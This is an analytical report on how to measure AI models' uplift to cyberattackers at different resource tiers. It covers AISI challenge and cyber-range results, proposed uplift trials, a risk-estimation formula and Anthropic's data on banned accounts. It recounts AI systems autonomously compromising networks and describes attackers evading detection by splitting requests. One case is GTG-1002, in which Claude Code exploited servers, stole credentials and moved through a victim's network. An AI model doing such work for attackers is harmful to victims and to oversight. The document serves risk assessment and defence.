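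Another problem with the speed figures is that they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slower participants finish who would otherwise have given up, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the real time saving could be larger than the trial shows.

These participants come closest to OC1, though they had only one working day and RAND's definition gives an amateur several days. Some technical participants may have approached OC2 in skill, but an OC2 professional has several weeks. The trial is therefore weak evidence about OC2 and no evidence about crews or states. It also measured uplift with commercial safeguards in place, so its result does not apply to amateurs using an open-weight model without those safeguards.

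Scoring partial progress would help with tasks that very few people finish. *Script Kiddie Uplift* divided each of its eight tasks into steps, which experts checked for feasibility. In its human study, 38 novices made 101 attempts, and those who received AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. Counting steps can detect smaller differences than counting completed tasks, but getting one step further does no harm if the attacker then gets stuck.

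### How the UK institute grades tasks

AISI mostly tests models without a human participant. Its capture-the-flag challenges have four grades, named after the people who should be able to solve them: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. Expert tasks require up to ten years of experience, according to the same announcement. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

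The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives the model's approximate score for each grade and its token budget.

| Grade | Success rate | Token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | 73% | 50 million |

The model scored higher on practitioner tasks than on the easier apprentice tasks, most likely because it had twenty times as many tokens for the practitioner tasks. The two sets of scores therefore aren't on the same scale.

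AISI also uses the 2.5-million-token limit when it estimates the length of tasks that models can complete alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in that narrower set even under the limit. Without it, their success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate the estimate reliably. The limit is useful for comparing models, but it is far too low to represent an attacker's budget. In AISI's latest test, the price of a more recent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, works out at about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost less than $6, and an OC1 amateur with $1,000 could buy more than 400 million.

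### Network ranges and larger token budgets

Even expert challenges test skills one at a time, as AISI acknowledges, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole intrusion. In The Last Ones, the model must complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

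In its first test, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview took over the corporate network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%, so the improvement from three to six could be luck.

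*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* examines how the token budget affects performance on these two ranges, using seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token count, so each tenfold increase in tokens improved it by about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Extra tokens help weak models less. In the AISI chart reproduced in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, GPT-4o's progress on The Last Ones flattens early, while the newest models' curves climb steeply past 1 million tokens.

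AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the designers planted no route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the simulated research network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The testers gave the models a computer with standard hacking tools, a connection to the network and a goal, but no passwords or hints.

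GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have counted as failures. The budgets that separate RAND's lower levels made almost no difference to who could afford the attack in this test, since even an amateur's $1,000 pays for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

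Access and defences would make a larger difference. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers might not get the same help. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, and AISI had turned off a Windows password protection because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result is therefore more worrying for the ordinary companies an OC2 professional attacks than for the guarded institutions an OC4 team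 attacks.

### An expert task and an expert attacker

A high score on expert tasks does not by itself show that a model helps experts, because an expert task is by definition one that an expert can already do. A model that solves 73% of them may be less reliable than the attacker it is supposed to help.

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, which AISI staff co-wrote, treats uplift as letting an attacker work as effectively as someone in a higher tier. In its example, a technical non-expert performs like an apprentice. By that definition, success on expert tasks is evidence of possible uplift to practitioners. AISI's scale has no grade above expert, so it can't be used to detect this kind of uplift to experts.

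Experts might still save time. Suppose a task takes an expert ten hours, and a model takes one hour and succeeds 73% of the time. An expert who tries the model first and does the task by hand if it fails will spend 3.7 hours on average. But if this kind of task makes up only 5% of an operation's labour, even a model that did it instantly would allow only 1.05 times as many operations. The model's score doesn't show whether the task is one of the expert's bottlenecks.

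Skill on separate tasks also does not guarantee a successful operation. The AI security company Irregular designs private challenges to test such skill. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models' success rate on the hardest challenges rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% late that year. The same models still had trouble in realistic networks, where they lost track of what they had learned, drifted from their plan and failed to recover from dead ends. Zero Energy suggests that the newest models have overcome much of this weakness, at least when no defender is responding.

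An assessor who wants to establish uplift to experts has to watch experts do the tasks that currently take most of their time, both with and without the model. AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test would help a human attacker.

### Specifications for OC2 and OC4

The table below sets out one possible test for each level. The sizes of the groups and the lengths of the tests are illustrative.

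| Setting | OC2 | OC4 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many more companies can one professional break into? | How much staff time does the model save in a long, covert operation? |
| Participants | 40 security professionals working alone, half of them with the new model | Four teams of ten specialists, each working once with the new model and once without |
| Time | 15 working days, after two days of practice | Six weeks per round, after a week of practice |
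| Money | $10,000 each for computing, tools and services | $115,000 per team in each round, then a smaller test with much more computing |
| AI tools for everyone | Existing public models | Existing public models, including open-weight ones that the team has modified |
| Access to the new model | An ordinary account; safeguards off if the weights may become public | A copy of the weights, without safeguards, that the team can retrain |
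| Help supplied | Public information about the companies | Access to one machine in the network, working exploits and files on the staff |
| Target | 20 simulated companies with ordinary security | A hardened network with a trained security team that also uses AI |
| Attempts | Any number on practice copies, one per company | Any number on practice copies, one per network |
| Main score | Companies fully compromised | Staff hours per useful result before detection |

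The OC2 participants can choose among 20 companies because opportunistic attackers look for weak victims. Counting the companies each participant compromises also gives more information than recording whether they succeeded at least once, since a professional who goes from two victims to six has tripled their throughput. If the test used only the OC4 network, nearly everyone might fail and the uplift would appear to be zero.

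The OC4 test compares each team with itself because few people are suitable and teams differ greatly. Two teams should use the model in the first round and two in the second, on networks of similar difficulty. Otherwise, what a team learns in the first round would be mistaken for an effect of the model. Following Zhang's suggestion for organised attackers, the specialists should have separate roles and work over many sessions, handing results to one another as a real unit would.

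RAND's OC4 budget works out to $100,000 per person per year. Ten people working for six weeks provide about 1.15 person-years of labour, which gives the $115,000. The extra test is included because the real attacker could spend a larger share of its money on computing. Detection ends the operation in this design, but an assessor could let teams try to regain entry if the main concern is how patient the attackers are.

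Both tests are expensive. If skilled labour costs $500,000 a year, as Rodriguez and colleagues assumed, the OC2 participants' time would cost about $1.15 million, and their budgets could add $400,000. The OC4 participants' time would cost about $4.6 million. An assessor who can't afford the OC2 test could shorten it by supplying more of the early steps, but should then limit the conclusion to the remaining steps.

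### What an OC4 test leaves out

Ten people working for six weeks supply about 1% of the labour in a full OC4 operation. A larger test would supply more of that labour, but no affordable test can include a state's infrastructure, intercepted communications, legal cover or human agents. A real attacker may also have studied the target for months before the first intrusion.

Testers can give the team the product of such work, like an employee's password or a map of the network. This makes the later phases more realistic, but it assumes that the earlier work succeeded. The test can't show whether the model would have helped an officer choose which employee to approach, or how often such approaches fail. The unaided baseline also stays uncertain, because a team of former government operators may know a state's secret tools but be unable to use them.

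The assessor can still make a limited claim, for example that four teams, given access and exploits at the start, needed half as many staff hours to move through a defended network and collect its documents. If those phases make up 40% of an operation's staff time, the saving is 20% of the total, enough for 1.25 times as many operations where labour is the limit. The test provides no evidence about the other 60%. The assessor should present the four teams' results separately, because an average would suggest more precision than four teams can give.

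A finding of no uplift would support a weaker claim than a finding of large uplift. A real service might have private data for retraining the model, or might use it in ways the testers never tried. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". For OC2, an assessor can reproduce most of the attacker's circumstances, so a well-run test that finds little uplift is at least somewhat reassuring. For OC4, the same result shows only that the model did not help these teams much with these phases, and a developer should not describe it as ruling out uplift to states.

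## Estimating risk by tier and checking it against real misuse

A test can show that a professional breaks into six companies with a model's help and only two without it, but not how many such professionals there are, how often they attack or how much their victims lose. Murray and colleagues tried to combine these quantities by estimating the yearly loss from particular kinds of attack, with and without AI, for attackers at each RAND level. An assessor can cautiously compare their estimates with what AI companies have seen attackers do.

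### Four numbers multiplied together

The calculation covers nine scenarios, from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments (OC1) to an intelligence service that steals weapon designs from a defence contractor (OC5). RAND's levels rank operations, but Murray and colleagues needed to count attackers, so they defined an OC3 actor as one whose operations reach OC3 at most. They favoured attacks with a long record, dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic, and kept only cases where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Because of that last rule, a finding of uplift in most of the nine scenarios is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

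Each scenario uses the same formula:

**expected yearly loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack**

They document one scenario in full, OC3 ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. They start from about 700 ransomware "affiliates", criminals who use a larger group's ransomware in return for a share of the proceeds. They assume 200 of these are groups of about ten people, 80 of the 200 attack companies of this size, and 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data. About 10 of those 32 get in by exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year.

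For the chance of success, they use ATT&CK's tactics as phases. They assume that the two preparatory phases always succeed and estimate nine others, from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting data. An attack counts as a success only if every phase works, so they multiply:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.064

A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom. The ransom figure is an average across all victims, since about 30% pay and those who do pay about $550,000. Ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% success rate, carry out 128 successful attacks and cause about $104 million in losses.

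The inputs are rough. Murray and colleagues think the number of groups could be anywhere from 1 to 40. They estimated the number of attempts in three ways, getting 150 from the hours an attack takes, 350 from known successes per criminal, and 400 from a guess about how often a group must succeed to stay motivated. They settled on 200. To get 350, they assumed that one attack in ten succeeds. With their own figure of 6.4% for the success rate, the same reasoning would give about 550 attempts, above the 500 they treat as a plausible maximum.

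### Turning benchmark scores into inputs

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It has no reliable difficulty ranking, so they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the results and asked an expert to check some of them.

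Estimators then considered a hypothetical AI that could solve a certain task and every easier one. They estimated how many groups there would be if attackers had this AI, how often those groups would attack, and how likely each phase would be to succeed. The calculation therefore represents an AI's benchmark score as the hardest task it can solve.

Real systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the researchers knew of came from an OpenAI system that had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones, so the estimators were judging an AI with quite different abilities.

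Neither benchmark tests persuasion, although phishing and ransom negotiation depend on it. For negotiation, the researchers used Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt a victim's files. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists CyberSecEval 3, which covers automated social engineering. Murray and colleagues also considered it, but they rejected most available benchmarks, often because these used multiple-choice questions or had a language model grade the answers.

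### Human experts and a language model

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For every input, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence level. They then discussed their answers at an online workshop and revised them. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates per person in each round, so the human panel worked only on that scenario.

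For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Both methods covered the ransomware scenario, so they can be compared. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total loss from AI than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Claude's estimates also sometimes fell as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes no sense because the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could.

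The human experts' answers also had problems. One expert gave the same estimate however capable the AI was, and another's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it. In a panel of nine, one odd answer can noticeably shift the average.

Some of the experts' disagreements were about criminals rather than AI, and a higher benchmark score would not settle them. One argument was that technical skill is not the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business. LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims take a threat more seriously from a name they recognise. Other experts expected newcomers to manage without an affiliation, for example by using old, public ransomware code. The experts agreed that AI could save groups a lot of time finding flaws and writing exploits, but some doubted that groups would use that time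 for more attacks, since these might attract the police.

### Volume uplift

Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as the increase in the number of attacks:

**volume uplift = (attempts per actor with AI × actors with AI) ÷ (attempts per actor without AI × actors without AI)**

Suppose 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year without AI, for a total of 1,000. With AI, 150 criminals each make 20 attempts a year, for a total of 3,000. The volume uplift is 3,000 ÷ 1,000, or 3.

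A total of 3,000 attempts could come from 300 criminals making 10 each or from 100 criminals making 30 each. In the first case AI has brought in 200 newcomers, some of whom may have been unable to attack before, while in the second it has only helped the existing criminals attack more often, which is throughput uplift. An assessor should therefore report the number of criminals and the attempts per criminal separately.

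For the ransomware scenario, Claude's most likely values were 10 groups making 200 attempts each without AI, and 12 groups making 215 attempts each with the AI of late 2025. That is a volume uplift of about 1.3, mostly from additional groups. With an AI that could solve the hardest tasks the researchers used, the values were 18 groups and 250 attempts each, for an uplift of about 2.2. These uplifts are approximate because the researchers' results use averages over the whole range of estimates instead of the most likely values. The range was wide, from about 4 to 58 groups with the AI of late 2025.

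### Results by level

The table shows how the expected yearly loss changed with the AI of late 2025, according to Claude's estimates.

| Scenario | Attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing | Redirecting a company's invoice payments | Largest rise |
| OC2 data breach | Entering with purchased passwords, then threatening to publish stolen data | Rises |
| OC2 access broker | Stealing passwords and selling them to other criminals | Rises |
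| OC3 denial of service | Overloading a bank's or retailer's systems | Rises |
| OC3 ransomware, small company | Stealing and encrypting data | Rises |
| OC3 ransomware, large company | The same, against better defences | Falls |
| OC4 sabotage, small utility | Causing local power cuts | Rises |
| OC4 sabotage, large utility | Cutting power to about a million customers | Rises |
| OC5 espionage | Stealing weapon designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Falls |

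Volume uplift was largest for OC1 phishing and OC2 data breaches, both with the AI of late 2025 and with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks. Claude attributed the phishing result to existing models already helping attackers research their targets and write personal emails. The data breach result is more surprising, because the number of attacks rose even though the AI of late 2025 made each attack no more likely to succeed.

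This finding gives limited support for testing uplift to the weaker tiers. Volume uplift depends entirely on quantities, and Claude and the human experts disagreed most about those. No human panel estimated either scenario, and the benchmarks don't measure the persuasion that phishing needs. The results also showed no consistent pattern from OC1 to OC5, so they don't establish that uplift shrinks as attackers become more capable.

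The number of attempts per actor was not the main cause of the change in any scenario. The reasons Claude gave included the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure. If Claude is right, AI will increase the risk from cyberattacks mainly through more attackers, higher success rates or greater damage per attack. But the human experts were split on this point.

The two falls are probably misleading. Claude suggested that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. Their method calculates an average from a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*, using (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6. Suppose the estimate without AI has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If Claude keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average drops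 to 10. The risk seems to have fallen by 26% although the most likely value hasn't changed. Claude often narrowed the range like this, particularly for OC5 espionage and for the size of ransoms from large companies.

The estimates are very uncertain even for the best-documented scenario, small-company ransomware. With the AI of late 2025, the middle 90% of Claude's estimates ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. For an AI that could solve the hardest tasks, they ran from $30 million to $2.9 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

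### Weaknesses in the calculation

Multiplying the probabilities of the phases compounds small errors. If an estimator is 10% too high on each of nine phases, the estimated chance of overall success will be about 2.4 times the true value.

The phases also depend on each other. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, and an attacker completes each phase against them 90% of the time. The other half have strong defences, which reduce this to 30%. The average for each phase is 60%, and multiplying that average across nine phases gives a 1% chance of success. The correct figure is 19%, because nearly all successes happen at weakly defended companies, where an attacker who has completed one phase will probably complete the next.

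Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking for the chance of success in each phase given success in the one before. This works if estimators remember that an attacker who has reached the eighth phase has probably found an easy victim. The researchers make such adjustments in their notes on the ransomware scenario. For example, they put an attacker's chance of mapping the network at 85%, partly because the attacker already has administrator rights by then. But estimators have to make these adjustments in their heads, for attacks both with and without AI.

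The calculation also treats partial success as failure. In the ransomware scenario, it counts no loss if a group steals a company's data but can't encrypt its files. Real groups can still demand money at that point, and Murray and colleagues note that the Cl0p gang increasingly relies on stolen data alone.

Each scenario has a fixed level of attacker, but AI might move people between levels. If a lone OC2 professional starts running ransomware attacks like an OC3 group, an estimator can add that person to the OC3 scenario, but nothing removes them from the OC2 scenarios. Adding up the losses from all nine scenarios could therefore count the same person's attacks twice.

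In OC3 ransomware, the researchers found no clear sign of target uplift, meaning a move from small victims to large ones. At OC4, more attackers chose large utilities, but successful attacks increased more at small utilities.

A more serious gap concerns attacks that nobody at a given level carries out today. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. Without AI, the number of such attacks is zero, so the volume uplift formula would divide by zero. The researchers also left amateur attacks on critical infrastructure out of their nine scenarios because such attacks seemed unrealistic. The scenarios therefore can't show whether AI has made them realistic, which is the kind of capability uplift that most needs a warning.

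The evidence is weakest for OC4 and OC5, because no human panel estimated how much AI helps these attackers and few of their operations are known. Murray and colleagues sensibly describe the phases of these attacks in less detail to avoid inventing facts, but Claude still had to give numbers for each phase.

The researchers assume that attackers can use an AI's full capabilities, with no safeguards in the way, and they leave out new defences. Both simplifications probably make the estimates too high. Claude's low figures lower the estimates, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

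### The benchmarks are out of date

Cybench scores rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on most of the same tasks later that year. The BountyBench figure was already out of date when Murray and colleagues ran their calculations in October 2025, because nobody had added newer models to its public results. They think this probably led them to underestimate the uplift at the time.

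AI has since gone well beyond these tasks. A typical Cybench task is a single puzzle, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra took over the whole Zero Energy network. The estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest tasks therefore probably fit today's AI better than the estimates for late 2025 do.

The risk estimates may also be too low. Once an AI can solve every task in a benchmark, further gains in capability don't raise its score or the estimated risk. An AI that can solve the hardest Cybench puzzle and one that can also carry out a two-day intrusion would get the same estimate. Assessors using this method for 2026 models need harder benchmarks and new estimates to go with them.

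### What attackers asked Claude to do

Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and recorded 13,873 uses of ATT&CK techniques. The accounts were chosen because they left enough detail to classify.

The 100-point risk score assigns up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much Claude could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or possible harm. None of these components directly measures staff, money or time, so the score doesn't translate into a RAND level. For example, a student and a member of a well-funded criminal group could both have accounts that score 50.

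The number of techniques an account used is no better as a guide. The median was 16, which Guru and colleagues say might, five years ago, have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation. An attacker can now get help with any of them from the same AI model.

The accounts give a clearer picture of which phases attackers wanted help with.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding defences, by any method | 84% |
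| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 55% |
| Moving to other machines in a network | 6.5% |

Most of this is preparation done before an attacker enters a network. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move between machines. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, partly because the scoring gives more weight to such activities.

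Over the year, the use of AI shifted slightly towards work inside networks. Between the first and second six months, requests for help finding user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with tool development fell by 12% and with phishing by 8.6%. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues think low- and mid-skilled attackers were increasingly using AI during live intrusions. They acknowledge better detection may explain part of the increase.

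### GTG-1002

The clearest case of a capable attacker is GTG-1002, the espionage group whose campaign Anthropic disrupted and reported in November 2025. The group's software let Claude Code run ordinary security-testing tools itself.

According to Guru and colleagues, Claude examined dozens of internet-facing services, exploited a flaw in a public web server and collected login credentials from the systems behind it. It used those credentials to move through the victim's cloud network, and prepared tens of thousands of internal records for removal. When it came across systems the operators hadn't anticipated, it changed its approach without waiting for instructions.

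This campaign is difficult to assign to a level. Espionage against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries suggests a state's routine operations, which would be OC4, but the open-source tools suggest a lower level. The AI also did work that would otherwise have needed a larger team, so a small group with the same software could leave similar traces in a victim's network.

The case is strong evidence that a capable attacker found it worthwhile to delegate most phases of an intrusion to AI. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody knows how many victims the attacker would have reached without Claude.

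### How detection distorts the sample

Anthropic can see only the attackers who use its models, and can ban only the ones it catches. Suppose 1,000 amateurs and 20 state operators misuse a model. If the company catches 40% of the amateurs and 5% of the state operators, its data will include 400 amateurs and one state operator, so state operators will make up 0.25% of the sample even though they are 2% of the attackers.

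Careful attackers can also split a task into harmless-looking requests or run an open-weight model on their own computers. Both tactics probably make the top tiers look rarer than they are. But investigators may spend more time on a suspected state group than on a teenager, which would make the top tiers look more common.

Google's data have a different bias. The attempts that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed came from known, usually state-backed groups, so amateurs would hardly appear. Neither company's sample shows what share of all AI-assisted attacks comes from each tier. Combining the samples would not fix this, because each underrepresents different attackers by an unknown amount.

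Detection can also distort the figures for each attack phase. A request to write malware is easy to recognise, but a request to list the computers on a network could come from any system administrator, so Guru and colleagues' figure of 6.5% for movement between machines may be too low. Refusals could also distort the figures if Claude turned down some kinds of help more often than others and attackers took those tasks elsewhere.

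Finally, the number of banned accounts can't simply replace the number of actors in Murray and colleagues' formula, because one group may use twenty accounts and several people may share a single account.

### Comparing the estimates with the evidence

The estimates and the observed misuse seem to differ on which phases of an attack AI matters most for. Murray and colleagues estimated that AI increased the chance of success most for running malicious code, doing the final damage and gaining initial access, and less for gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. In Anthropic's data, attackers mostly wanted help with writing malware and avoiding defences, and seldom with moving between machines.

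Much of this disagreement comes from how Murray and colleagues set up the calculation. In the ransomware scenario, they assume that preparing tools always succeeds, and they don't include a separate phase for avoiding defences. They expect improvements in either to appear elsewhere, for example as a better chance of running malicious code without setting off an alarm. The scenario therefore can't directly show uplift in the two activities that attackers most often asked Claude for help with. Frequent use also doesn't prove a large gain, since an attacker may ask for help with a task that was already easy.

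The estimates and Anthropic's data also appear to conflict on phishing, which had the largest estimated uplift but made up a falling share of the activity in the data during the year. These findings could both be true, because the data cover only what people did with Claude, while the estimates compare attacks everywhere with a world without AI. Phishers might have moved to other AI models, or Claude might have become stricter about writing phishing emails, while the total number of phishing attacks grew.

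GTG-1002 fits the estimates less well. Claude had suggested that AI would hinder top-level espionage, but within weeks of the calculations Anthropic reported this spy campaign, which relied on AI for most of its work. The campaign doesn't refute the OC5 result, since it was probably below OC5 and had a different kind of target. Still, together with the statistical problem, it is a good reason not to tell a developer that AI makes the strongest attackers less dangerous.

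The ransomware estimates are too wide for current evidence to contradict them. A count of 30 OC3 groups attacking small companies next year would fit both the range without AI (1 to 40) and the range with it (4 to 58). A better test would follow the same kinds of groups over several years and record their failed attempts as well as their successes.

AI companies could help assessors by publishing more about the resources behind misuse. A company can often link accounts that belong to the same group, and it knows when they were active and how much they spent on its models. Even if it published these figures only in broad ranges and without names, an assessor could begin to estimate the attackers' tiers.
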